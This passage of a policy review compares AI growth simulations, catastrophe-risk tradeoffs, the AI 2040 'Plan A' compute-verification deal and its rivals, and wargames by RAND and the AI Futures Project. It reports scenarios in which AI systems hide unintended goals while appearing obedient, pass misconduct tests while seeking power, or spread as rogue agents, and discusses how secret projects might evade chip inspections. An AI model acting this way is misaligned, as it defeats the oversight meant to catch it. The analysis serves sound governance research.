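They then vary two inputs that governments can influence. In the limited-access scenario, export restrictions and similar barriers lower the access input to 0.5 in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China. GDP in these countries is about one percentage point lower than with full access, a loss of roughly a third of their gain. Advanced economies and China are barely affected. In the enhanced-preparedness scenario, every emerging or low-income country reaches the level of the best-prepared country in its group. This narrows the gap with rich countries but leaves a large one, and world GDP rises only marginally.

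Cerutti and colleagues don't model the two changes together, but their formula shows how they would interact. If emerging Asia's productivity gain is 100 with full access and present preparedness, restricting access cuts it to 50. Raising the region's preparedness index from 0.50 to 0.63, the level of Malaysia, the best-prepared country in the group, lifts the gain from 50 to 63 under restricted access and from 100 to 126 under full access. Better preparedness therefore adds twice as much under full access, which makes access and preparedness complements. This result comes entirely from the choice to multiply the two inputs. If a well-prepared country could find ways around a chip shortage, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek has partly done, preparedness would matter more when access was restricted, and the two might be substitutes.

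In this model, regulation is a source of growth. Regulation and ethics contribute 0.15 to India's preparedness score of 0.49, compared with 0.22 in the United States. If India closed that gap, its score would rise to 0.56 and its productivity gain from AI would grow by about 14%. Countries score higher if they have sound legal institutions and laws that adapt to digital business. The model does not include limits on how capable an AI system may be, so the IMF result is not evidence that the economic benefits of strict safety rules cover their costs.

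### Trade, infrastructure and the WTO's forecasts

The World Trade Organization (WTO) looks further ahead, to 2040, and expects much larger effects. Its economists start from Aghion and Bunel's optimistic estimate for the United States and adjust it for each country's occupations and digital infrastructure. They also assume, based partly on a business survey, that AI lowers trade costs, including translation costs by 25.5% and logistics costs by 19.5%. The longer period, higher productivity estimate and cheaper trade probably explain most of the difference from the IMF's figures.

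The WTO's *Making trade and AI work together to the benefit of all* (2026) describes three scenarios. In tech divergence, highly skilled workers see the largest productivity gains and poorly connected countries stay behind. In policy catch-up, those countries close half of the gap in digital infrastructure, and the largest gains shift to medium-skilled workers. Tech catch-up adds the assumption that AI becomes as productive everywhere as it is in the best-performing region. The results for the world in 2040 are increases over a future without AI:

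| | Tech divergence | Policy catch-up | Tech catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 12.0% | 12.2% | 13.2% |
| Trade | 33.7% | 35.5% | 36.7% |
| Income from capital | 17.6% | 17.3% | 18.4% |
| Income of low-skilled workers | 7.2% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Income of high-skilled workers | 3.4% | 3.2% | 3.6% |

In the scenario, the investment in infrastructure adds at most 0.2 percentage points to world GDP, and that figure also reflects a change in which workers gain the most. Another full percentage point comes from assuming that AI works equally well everywhere, which no government can bring about simply by deciding to.

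World totals don't show most of what poorer countries could gain from AI. In the foreword to the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025), Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala writes that lower-income economies would gain 8% by 2040 if they failed to catch up, compared with 14% for high-income ones. If they closed half the infrastructure gap and adopted AI more widely, they could gain 15%. Wider adoption probably accounts for much of the extra gain, as it seems to in the table. Better networks may well be necessary for wider adoption, but the simulation doesn't show that they are enough.

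The WTO also recommends open markets for chips and other goods that AI depends on. Trade in these goods reached $4.18 trillion in 2025, about 17% of world trade, so barriers could be costly. But none of the three scenarios changes tariffs or export controls, so the case for openness rests on general trade economics and on simulations like the IMF's limited-access scenario. The WTO also cautions that markets that are open only because they lack rules may hold back adoption, since people won't use AI they don't trust with their data.

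### Why GATE favours enormous investment

The IMF and WTO economists assume how much AI will raise productivity. In Epoch AI's GATE, the gain depends on how much the model's single planner chooses to invest.

A rough calculation shows why such a planner would want to spend so much. World output is around $110 trillion a year, and workers receive about half. If AI could take over a tenth of all paid work at little running cost, that work would be worth about $5.5 trillion a year. A planner who wanted a 10% annual return could justify spending $55 trillion to automate it. If full automation seems achievable, the potential gain is ten times larger. Under GATE's default settings, the best level of AI investment is therefore far above what companies actually spend, although the result depends heavily on how difficult full automation turns out to be.

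GATE includes no regulator and no risk of disaster. A user could imitate a strict rule by making automation slower or more expensive, but the model would then show only the lost output and not any benefit from reduced danger. It also cannot test openness, because its world has a single planner and no borders. Its results are best read as an estimate of how strong the economic pressure to build AI will be, which is useful for judging how hard a slowdown would be to maintain.

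### Growth and catastrophe on the same scale

The IMF and WTO studies recommend faster adoption and wider access. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend adopting a possibly dangerous technology slowly at first, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can avoid disaster only by holding back. These conclusions can differ even if the models assume AI will be equally productive, because the economic simulations measure income, while the other models also include the chance of losing everything.

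Jones's estimate that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption makes it possible to compare the two. Suppose AI raises everyone's consumption by 4% from now on. An added risk of immediate extinction cancels that benefit once it exceeds about one-sixth of 4%, or 0.7%. The same calculation gives these thresholds:

| Simulation | Rise in world GDP | Added extinction risk that cancels it |
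|---|---|---|
| IMF, low productivity gain | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| IMF, high productivity gain | 4% | 0.7% |
| WTO, tech catch-up | 13.2% | 2% |

This calculation favors AI, because it ignores future generations and the full gains take 10 or 15 years to arrive. AI researchers' median estimates of existential risk, 5% or 10%, are well above all three thresholds. Someone who accepts those estimates could agree with every number in the economic simulations and still reject the policy advice based on them.

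However, this comparison should count only the risk that a given policy adds, which varies a great deal. Training nurses in Senegal to use an existing AI system adds almost nothing to the danger of losing control of a more advanced one, while selling large numbers of advanced chips to a new competitor at the frontier might add much more. Much of what the IMF recommends, such as better internet connections and digital skills, is closer to the nurse training. The conflict with the catastrophe models is therefore narrower than it looks, but it remains because wider use of AI also brings in money that developers can spend on the next generation of systems.

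The two approaches conflict most directly on export controls. In the IMF's limited-access scenario, regions that produce about a fifth of world output lose about 1% of their GDP, or 0.2% of world GDP. By the same arithmetic, the restrictions would be worth that loss if they lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 3 in 10,000. Weighting losses by population instead of output would raise that threshold several times over, because most people live in the countries that lose. Neither the IMF nor the WTO estimates whether restrictions would lower the risk, and restrictions might raise it if they made rival governments more hostile.

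## Which strategies do the detailed superintelligence scenarios compare, and how do they rank them?

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, writes long year-by-year stories about the danger of losing control of AI and how governments might respond. Its latest story compares six policy mixes, and the writers give odds for most of them.

### From a forecast to a plan

*AI 2027*, which the group published in April 2025, is a forecast. The fictional American company OpenBrain automates most of its own research in 2027, and its progress becomes ten times faster. China steals one of its models, which pushes both sides to move faster. OpenBrain's next system, Agent-4, outperforms human researchers and has goals its makers did not intend, but it appears to obey them. The story then splits into two branches, a race and a slowdown. The group later summarized its prediction as either extinction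 or an irreversible concentration of power.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which followed in July 2026, mainly recommends a strategy, Plan A. Its six writers don't expect governments to adopt their preferred plan, but they describe what they predict would happen if governments did. In their method, which they call scenario scrutiny, an advocate tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which a policy succeeds, and finds out where the story breaks down. They believe most AI policy proposals would fail this test.

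*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the October 4, 2026 version of the scenario, which the group keeps revising. In that version, companies would fully automate AI research in 2030 if nobody stopped them. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI dominates the 2028 election. In 2029 the American president proposes a deal to China, which accepts because it fears unemployment, rogue AI and what the United States would do with superintelligence. The two governments pause all new training runs but let companies keep running existing models. Most of the world joins within the year.

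Research restarts in 2030 under four principles. First, regulators slow progress whenever they need more time to be confident that it is safe. Second, companies publish almost all their AI research so that rivals and auditors can spot dangerous training or attempts to give a model hidden loyalties, but customers' use of AI stays private. Third, access to AI spreads, because dozens of companies in many countries can catch up once the algorithms are public and the frontier moves slowly. Fourth, progress has to be reversible. A government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a published idea, so the member countries steer companies towards using more hardware and away from inventing better algorithms.

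AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and capability then stops rising while alignment research catches up. A careful move to superintelligence begins in 2040.

Even on this slow path, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and fees on compute and robots fund a payment of $45,000 to every American adult that year. People elsewhere receive $1,200 on average, which the writers call a concession to politics. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubts that 50% growth in one year is realistic, and the writers say they are unsure of their economic figures. Much slower growth would not make the safety measures less useful, but governments would have less money to keep voters' support as jobs disappear.

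### How inspectors would account for the chips

Plan A relies on checking hardware because frontier AI requires it. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the same reason first in its case for checking compute. Hardware is also easier to track than software, which can cross a border in seconds. Advanced chips come from a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China, and a single Dutch company makes the lithography machines those factories need. The largest data centres are visible from space.

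The first step is a public declaration. *AI 2040* measures compute in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 of them, worth about $100 million, declare their major purchases, and chip factories and other suppliers declare their sales. Analysts from many countries compare the records, so a company can hide a purchase only if its supplier also hides the sale. Each side then sends inspectors to the other's sites. Within a year, the accounts cover every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents.

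About 1% of chip sales cannot be traced, mostly because smugglers kept no records of their customers or owners scrapped old chips. Satellite images reveal half of the missing compute in undeclared data centres. To find the rest, both governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

The 0.001% threshold implies a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents, so the missing half a percent amounts to 1.4 million, which is 140 times the holding that triggers the first declarations. By 2034 the world total in the scenario has reached 60 billion, and 1.4 million is only about 0.002% of that. The growth of everyone else's compute puts a secret project further behind each year if it has to keep up with the public ones, but does much less to stop a project that only has to build something dangerous.

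During the count, both sides install devices in each other's data centres to check that nobody is training a new model. Training, unlike ordinary use, changes a model's internal settings. This difference is harder to detect than it sounds, because companies now train models partly by having them attempt tasks repeatedly, which involves a lot of ordinary running.

Scott Alexander, who rewrote parts of the scenario, describes its end point in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them all into licensed data centres that both sides audit. In their summary of an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of the initial equipment at a few billion dollars. Verification would then add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

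Large data centres are probably the easiest to inspect. Harack (2025) points out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles. States could also run several independent checks on each data centre, including security features inside the chips and separate monitoring devices attached to them, so that a cheat would have to defeat more than one.

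The last part of the scheme is a punishment called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that each country's centres are within easy reach of the other's armed forces. If the deal collapses, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy them to prevent that. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia. A country that cheats therefore loses much of the hardware it would need to win a race, and few people need to die.

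This threat is weak at the start because the hostage data centres do not exist when the governments sign. Five years later, all the compute that existed before the deal would be less than 0.5% of the world total, so almost all compute could be in hostage data centres. The deal is therefore easiest to break in its first years, when neither side has much experience of the other keeping its word.

### The alternatives as policy mixes

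*AI 2040* also sketches four other strategies for the United States, called Plans B, C, D and S. In a supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*, Eli Lifland splits Plan C in two. The six differ in all three policy levers:

| Plan | Regulation | Safety investment | Relations with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | Each country limits its own companies | Very large, over several years | Verified deal |
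| B: sabotage | One project under the president's control | Safety work during the lead this gains | Cyberattacks or physical attacks |
| C+: domestic regulation | Rules that slow US companies by at least two months | Safety work during the delay | Rivalry, with tools such as export controls |
| C: spending the lead | No rules that slow companies | Leading company gives up at least a month | Rivalry |
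| D: racing | Light | At least 1% of resources | Rivalry |
| S: shutdown | Ban on frontier progress for years | Alignment research on existing systems | Global moratorium |

In the stories for Plans B and C, other countries want to check that the United States is keeping its promises, but it refuses to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. In Plan B, the conflict escalates from hacking to physical sabotage, until the president has to choose in 2031 between handing control to AI systems and risking war. In Plan C, the leading company pauses, its competitors narrow its lead, and AI companies persuade the president that they can devote a fifth of their compute to safety and still stay ahead of China. In Plan D, AI takes over coding in early 2030 and becomes superintelligent about a year later.

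The writers are sympathetic to Plan S and think it might be better than Plan A. It is also simpler, so officials are less likely to get it wrong. They still prefer Plan A because they expect a shutdown to collapse into another race within a decade or so. Alignment researchers would have learned less by then because they would have had only older systems to study.

### What each lever is worth

Lifland estimated how each plan would turn out if governments or companies tried it from early 2029. "Takeoff" is the time from an automated coder to an AI capable of taking over. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. Hamamoto reports these figures from the supplement as it stood on October 4, 2026. The last column gives the range of odds from five of the writers.

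| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

These percentages are Lifland's own judgements, not simulation results. He has little confidence in the exact values but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. The comparison is also uneven, because the group worked through Plan A year by year and only briefly sketched the others. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that nobody has publicly written up the competing proposals as scenarios in similar depth.

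Still, the table shows what Lifland believes about each lever. From racing to the verified deal, the chance of avoiding a takeover rises by 47 percentage points, in three steps:

| Change | Extra takeoff time | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| D to C: the leading company spends part of its lead | about 0.1 years | 15 points |
| C to C+: domestic regulation | about 0.4 years | 5 points |
| C+ to A: verified deal and open research | about 4.5 years | 27 points |

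The first step, a delay of about five weeks, surprisingly accounts for almost a third of the total gain. Perhaps those weeks come at the most dangerous moment, or Lifland may assume that a company willing to slow down is also more careful in other ways. If he does assume this, a law that forced a careless company to wait five weeks would achieve less.

Domestic regulation and the deal are probably complements. Compared with racing, C+ gains 20 points and Plan A gains 47, so adding the deal to domestic regulation gains 27 points. The two would be substitutes only if a deal without domestic rules gained more than that, which seems unlikely because a treaty slows companies only through the laws of the countries they work in.

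The sabotage in Plan B doesn't seem worth the risk. Plan B has a slightly better chance than C+ of avoiding a takeover but no better chance of a great future, presumably because war and presidential control of AI spoil some of the futures in which humans stay in charge.

The estimates also imply how much additional safety research reduces the risk of takeover. Plan D allows 200 researcher-years of safety work and has a 75% risk of takeover, compared with a million researcher-years and a 28% risk under Plan A. If the extra research explained the whole difference, each 1% increase in research would lower the risk by about 0.1% of its current level. That is ten times the low value Jones used to calculate how much society should spend, but each additional year of work would still reduce the risk very little.

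All five writers who gave odds think racing is the most likely course, so a campaign's chance of success matters as much to an advocate as the ranking of the strategy it promotes. By Lifland's figures, replacing a race with Plan A (the deal) gains 47 points, and replacing it with C+ (domestic regulation) gains 20. A campaign for domestic regulation therefore does as much good as one for the deal if it is about 2.4 times as likely to succeed, and more if domestic regulation makes a later deal easier.

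The writers disagree most about how dangerous racing would be. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover range from 70% to 81% under Plan A, but from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Ryan Greenblatt) under Plan D. The deal therefore raises that chance by at least 60 percentage points in Kokotajlo's view and by at most 26 in Greenblatt's. Someone who shares Greenblatt's view has much less reason to accept a large risk of war or tyranny to get the deal.

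### Greenblatt's plans and mutual sabotage

Greenblatt (2025) earlier described a set of plans that also range from strong international cooperation to almost no effort. Plan A allows ten years for safety work, and Plan B allows one to three years. Plan C allows two to nine months, which is the leading company's head start over its competitors. In Plan D, a small team inside a company works with little compute or support from management. Plan E involves no serious effort. He estimated the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

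The two sets of estimates rank the plans in the same order but differ on how safe the best one is. The lowest estimate of the risk under Plan A in *AI 2040* is 19%, nearly three times Greenblatt's earlier 7%. Some of the gap may come from different definitions, because Lifland's figures cover poor versions of each plan as well as good ones, and his Plan A has a six-year takeoff.

Another common division has four strategies: a worldwide halt backed by the ability to switch AI development off, an American national project, light regulation that leaves companies in charge, and mutual threats of sabotage. The first is close to Plan S and the third to Plan D. This division gives no odds and focuses on what each strategy needs to work, whether a government could later switch from it to a better one, and what a successful ending would look like. A halt has a clear ending, since work resumes once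 researchers know how to do it safely. But it gives up benefits in the meantime, and the United States would lose its lead and might have to expose secrets to inspectors.

The fourth branch has no counterpart in *AI 2040*, where sabotage is either one-sided, as in Plan B, or agreed in advance, as in Plan A. Its best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, by secretly corrupting a training run or, if necessary, bombing the data centre. Supporters believe the AI powers are already in this position because large AI projects are easy to sabotage.

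MAIM needs no treaty, which makes it easier to start than Plan A. But each government has to spy on its rivals to learn how far they have got, and a wrong estimate may lead it to attack a harmless project or to attack too late. Plan A's open research would let both sides see each other's progress. MAIM also includes no programme for using the delay it creates, so it seems more useful for pushing governments towards a deal than as a replacement for one.

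### Who would agree to this, and who would run it?

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that a stress test cannot assume the political change the whole policy depends on. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside politics and greed.

Kokotajlo answered on a Lawfare podcast that assuming adoption helps present the recommendations and check their consequences. Alexander adds that the plan should serve as a minimum standard, so that voters can ask whether a politician's proposal leads anywhere as good. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, tells people who think it will never happen to start working on an alternative. These are good reasons to publish such a plan, but they don't make it more likely to happen. The writers themselves give it odds of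 3–15%, and so concede most of what Friedman says.

A reader commenting under the AI Futures Project's launch post thinks two political steps need more attention. First, politicians would have to see AI and China as one issue, while most now treat them as separate. Second, a government that became frightened of AI companies might take them over. Only Plan B comes close to a takeover, and the commenter doubts that a deal with China is compatible with private ownership.

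Plan A's supporters say it prevents a concentration of power, since many companies catch up and each country regulates only its own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the open research but objects that the plan has no decision procedures. The plan describes in detail how governments would monitor everyone's compute, but not how they would settle a disagreement. This gap is serious because somebody has to decide in 2035 that capability must stop rising and in 2040 that it may rise again, and a country that benefits from the pause will not want to end it. The members also split compute and robots 35% to the United States, 20% to China and 45% to everyone else, which China might not accept for long.

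Some critics fear that the inspections would lead to authoritarian government. Zvi replies that dealing with a large problem often has real drawbacks, and that this does not make the measures authoritarian. At first the burden would fall on few people, because the smallest holding that inspectors have to trace is worth about $18 million, but that might change. In Gundlach and colleagues' model, a dollar buys 3.9 times as much effective compute each year, so the effective compute that costs $18 million at the start would cost about $20,000 five years later. Inspectors would then have to watch universities and small firms, or give up. Plan A holds back better algorithms partly to delay this, and the objection is much stronger if the plan fails to do so.

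### Secret projects and a broken deal

Publishing research helps inspectors, but it also helps anyone with hidden chips, because a secret project could copy every new method the day it appeared. The plan therefore pushes companies towards improvements that a secret project would struggle to use, such as methods that work only at enormous scale. The group calculates that a project with the untraced chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

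That holds only if nobody discovers a radically cheaper way to build AI. Commenters under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* suggest that a secret project might develop a brain-like design. The reply is that sudden leaps that need far less compute than frontier systems have been rare. That is true, but the record comes from human researchers, and the scenario has AI systems as good as the best of them by the mid-2030s. The group acknowledges that it is very uncertain about the future of AI.

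The deal also has to last eleven years, from 2029 to 2040, but according to Friedman, the group's own analysis gives about a 48% chance that it collapses or is seriously impaired within ten. Alexander thinks the biggest risk is going too slowly, so that the agreement breaks first, and he points to the short lives of some arms-control treaties.

If every deal that survived ten years ended without a takeover, broken or damaged deals would have to end well about 42% of the time for the 48% to fit with Lifland's 72%. The comparable figure for a race from the start is 25%. The higher figure is possible because the safety research would survive the breakdown, while much of the new hardware would be lost. Plan A's advantage therefore depends heavily on how the deal ends if it does not last.

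A rising power usually cannot credibly promise how it will behave once it is stronger. The deal might become more stable with time, because advanced AI might be able to enforce such promises. The blog Bayesian Investor warns that this ability will be weak in the early years, when the agreement depends on it. The hostage data centres are also a weak safeguard in those years.

People who want a shutdown reach a different conclusion. *What's the plan for Plan A legislation?*, written by one of them, calls a handover to AI in little more than a decade abhorrent and argues that political momentum favours Plan S anyway. The usual reply is that any ban would eventually end, and the world would then face the same choice again. Which side is right depends on how long each kind of agreement would last and how hard alignment is, and nobody has good evidence on either.

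### A plan for 2029 and a forecast for 2027

The group's forecasts moved several times in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI was improving faster at long programming tasks. His own forecast was therefore already earlier than the timeline in *AI 2040* when that scenario came out. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened the forecasts only slightly.

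The November change was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows things down. At that point, a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, who expected this milestone soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

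If they are right, a deal in 2029 would come too late. In the racing scenario of *AI 2040*, the superhuman researcher arrives in mid-2030 and superintelligence in early 2031. If the superhuman researcher arrived in mid-2027 instead and the interval stayed the same, superintelligence would arrive in early 2028, months before the election that puts AI at the top of the political agenda. Even if the superhuman researcher arrived as late as December 2027, superintelligence would probably arrive before the next president took office. Lifland's 72% would not apply, because it is for a deal that begins about a year before AI automates coding.

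Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it can't be carried out by then or has no fallback in case progress takes longer.

Starting the same deal earlier is difficult because the first count of the world's chips takes a year. Governments could pause training before they can check one another, but they would then have to trust each other at first, which Plan A is designed to avoid. In August, the group suggested that it may be good to start with domestic regulation instead and expand it into an international agreement later. It argued that if American companies slowed down, China would too, because it would have fewer advanced models to learn from and fewer algorithms to steal.

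One of its proposals would require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety work that outsiders can see, leaving 5% for everything else. In September, Kokotajlo cited estimates to a US Senate subcommittee that the leading companies use about half their compute for AI research, and said that cutting this to around 10% would slow the race considerably. Another proposal would let companies automate AI research only with models that are at least nine months old. These rules need no foreign inspectors, so a government could introduce them much faster than a treaty. By Lifland's figures, however, the chance of takeover is still 55% with domestic regulation but no deal.

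Some preparation makes sense under either forecast. The group's September summary for policymakers recommends tracking compute, enforcing existing export controls and funding research on verification. Harack also expects early research to make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. If AI advances more slowly than the November forecast predicts, the verification tools would be ready for a deal in 2029. Otherwise, governments would at least know more about where the chips are when they need to stop them.

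## What happens when people or language models play out the choices?

In *AI 2040*, the writers decide how every government responds. In a tabletop exercise, other people play the governments, and they may reject a deal that seemed sensible in theory. Researchers have also begun giving these roles to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which lets them run hundreds of games without having to assemble people.

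### Roles, turns and rulings

Organisers first decide which actors matter. Intelligence Rising typically has four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The teams play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and organisers can add another company if more people want to play. A full game lasts four to five hours.

In each turn, a facilitator describes the situation, the players bargain and decide, and the facilitator rules on what happens next. Players can use regulation, investment and cooperation as moves. For example, a government team might restrict its companies, fund them, take them over or offer its rival a treaty. If the team tries something the organisers never thought of, the facilitator has to decide on the spot whether it works. One player in an AI Futures Project exercise found it frustrating that creative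 strategies depended on such hurried rulings.

Players also have to act on incomplete information. In the AI Futures Project's exercises, the person playing the AI draws its goals at random. These may be the goals its developers intended, quite different ones, or a mixture, and the other players have to judge the AI by what it does. RAND, which runs shorter exercises, holds back an important development until the second turn.

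### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. They found that AI races made the game world unstable, and that good endings almost always required coordination between actors with strong reasons to compete. This applied to companies as well as countries. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but often had trouble keeping them intact.

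If countries as well as companies have to coordinate, domestic regulation will rarely be enough, because it doesn't bind the other country's companies. Nationalisation can end a conflict between a company and its own government, another common difficulty in the games, but two national projects can still race each other. Nationalisation might make a treaty easier to reach by reducing the number of parties, or harder by turning a commercial contest into a military one.

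The need for coordination is partly built into the game's rules, because its designers decided what counts as a good ending and how much coordination improves the odds of reaching one. The players' trouble keeping agreements is better evidence, since it depends more on their own choices. But it still comes from facilitators' observations, and some facilitators helped create the game.

Ross Gruetzemacher, one of those creators, told Axios that attempts to make the game much shorter had not worked. His team also finds the board game more instructive than its online version. However, someone who had played both a 90-minute exercise and an AI Futures Project exercise that took more than six hours thought they had learned about as much from each. These views concern what players learn, but an analyst who wants evidence about policy may need something different, such as many short runs of the same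 situation.

### Crisis meetings at RAND

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises come closer to that. Each takes two hours, needs no preparation and has ten to sixteen players. The players usually act as senior officials advising the American president on national security, and they discuss options their fictional staffs have prepared. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, with politics otherwise much like today's. Rich Girven of RAND reported 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with the stated aim of "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

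*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six of these runs. Players first learned that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked the government for support. Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to speed up AI development, and they looked for sensitive or even classified data that the government could share with AI companies.

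The participants disagreed about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about AI itself wanted to obstruct Chinese progress or speed up American development. Those who cared more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Everyone had heard the same briefing, so the split came from their beliefs about how much there was to gain from AI and how dangerous it was.

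In effect, some of these players saw the race as a prisoner's dilemma and others saw it as a coordination game. The models of two competing states leave out such disagreement because they give each state a single set of payoffs. A government whose advisers disagree about which game they are in will struggle to convince a rival that it prefers restraint.

Time pressure made this worse. Players who thought the first to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures and would have little time to negotiate with anyone.

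### Who attacked Los Angeles?

In another RAND scenario, the obstacle to cooperation was that nobody knew who was responsible for a cyberattack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs that began in spring 2025. In the story, an attack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, it turns out that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems around the world.

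Before they knew this, the players had to plan for several possible culprits. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. They thought they couldn't do both, because a government can hardly mobilise against a country while asking it to collaborate closely. Fear of further attacks made them favour more aggressive action.

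In this exercise, both governments might want to cooperate against a common threat and still end up in a confrontation because one of them has misread an accident as an attack. In the race models, governments fail to cooperate for a different reason: they gain by racing or expect the other side to race. Better inspection of data centres would help only if it also helped to trace the attack. A direct line between the governments might do more, but nobody in the exercise played China, so the runs give no evidence of how its government would have responded to a call.

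Players did find some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of essential infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted to shut down infected machines selectively, but pointed out that the government had little ability to do so and would need help from the companies that make and run the machines. Some suggested building in physical shutdown switches. A government would have to require those switches before the crisis, so this emergency response depends on earlier regulation.

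Fifty people took part in the four runs. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group had eleven officials and no analysts, while another had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. Because the mix varied so much and the organisers made small changes to the scenario between runs, differences between the groups are hard to interpret. The question of who was responsible came up in all four groups, so it is less likely to reflect one profession's habits.

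RAND has since used the format for other crises and in other countries. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), players facing an AI-assisted biological threat asked for better disease surveillance, monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, and stronger intelligence. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played Cabinet members.

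All these exercises begin once something has gone wrong, because RAND expects American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises. Some groups also ask what could have prevented the crisis. Still, the exercises are better for finding out what a government would need in an emergency than for choosing between, say, a licensing law and a treaty.

### When the weaker side wants a pause

The AI Futures Project starts its exercises earlier and assigns separate players to the rivals. It held about 25 exercises while writing *AI 2027*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a later one in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people took part, including players in the roles of a US president and chief of staff, one person who represented everyone working on AI safety, and Adler, who played a rogue AI.

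A player in two other exercises has described how they ended. In one, which resembled Plan A in *AI 2040*, the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government was the one more worried and competent than expected, while the other human players behaved roughly as expected, and the AIs won easily.

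The player's explanation is bargaining power. If talks fail, the United States can carry on and probably win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover. China therefore accepts almost any American offer that gives it a share of the future. But China has little to offer an American government that leads the race and isn't afraid of a takeover. In the game, China couldn't even win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States.

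In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, the laggard is the main obstacle to a joint pause. The results differ because the model assumes both states fear losing control equally, while the organisers of the second exercise gave China a much greater fear of it than the United States. If both results hold under their own assumptions, a pause requires the leader to be afraid and the laggard to be at least somewhat afraid, and even strong fear in the laggard cannot make up for a confident leader.

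But each game was run only once, so the change of government is not the only possible explanation. The AI's goals came from a random draw, and in the second game it was very power-seeking, within some ethical limits. That game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, and Kokotajlo thinks China could have played more boldly.

The second game also produced complications that a simpler model would miss. American companies tested their AI for flagrant misconduct, which it avoided, so they never discovered that its goal was to gain power. During a struggle for control of one company, it mattered who could physically reach the computers and write the AI's standing instructions. Missile strikes then destroyed much of the world's compute, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important, because each month's production now added proportionally more to what was left. A plan that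 relies on destroying data centres, as Plan A does if its deal collapses, should account for this effect.

### Language models as users, developers and regulators

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large play a version of the regulation game by Alalawi and colleagues. Three copies of the same model play a user, a developer and a regulator, and choose without talking to one another, either once or over ten rounds.

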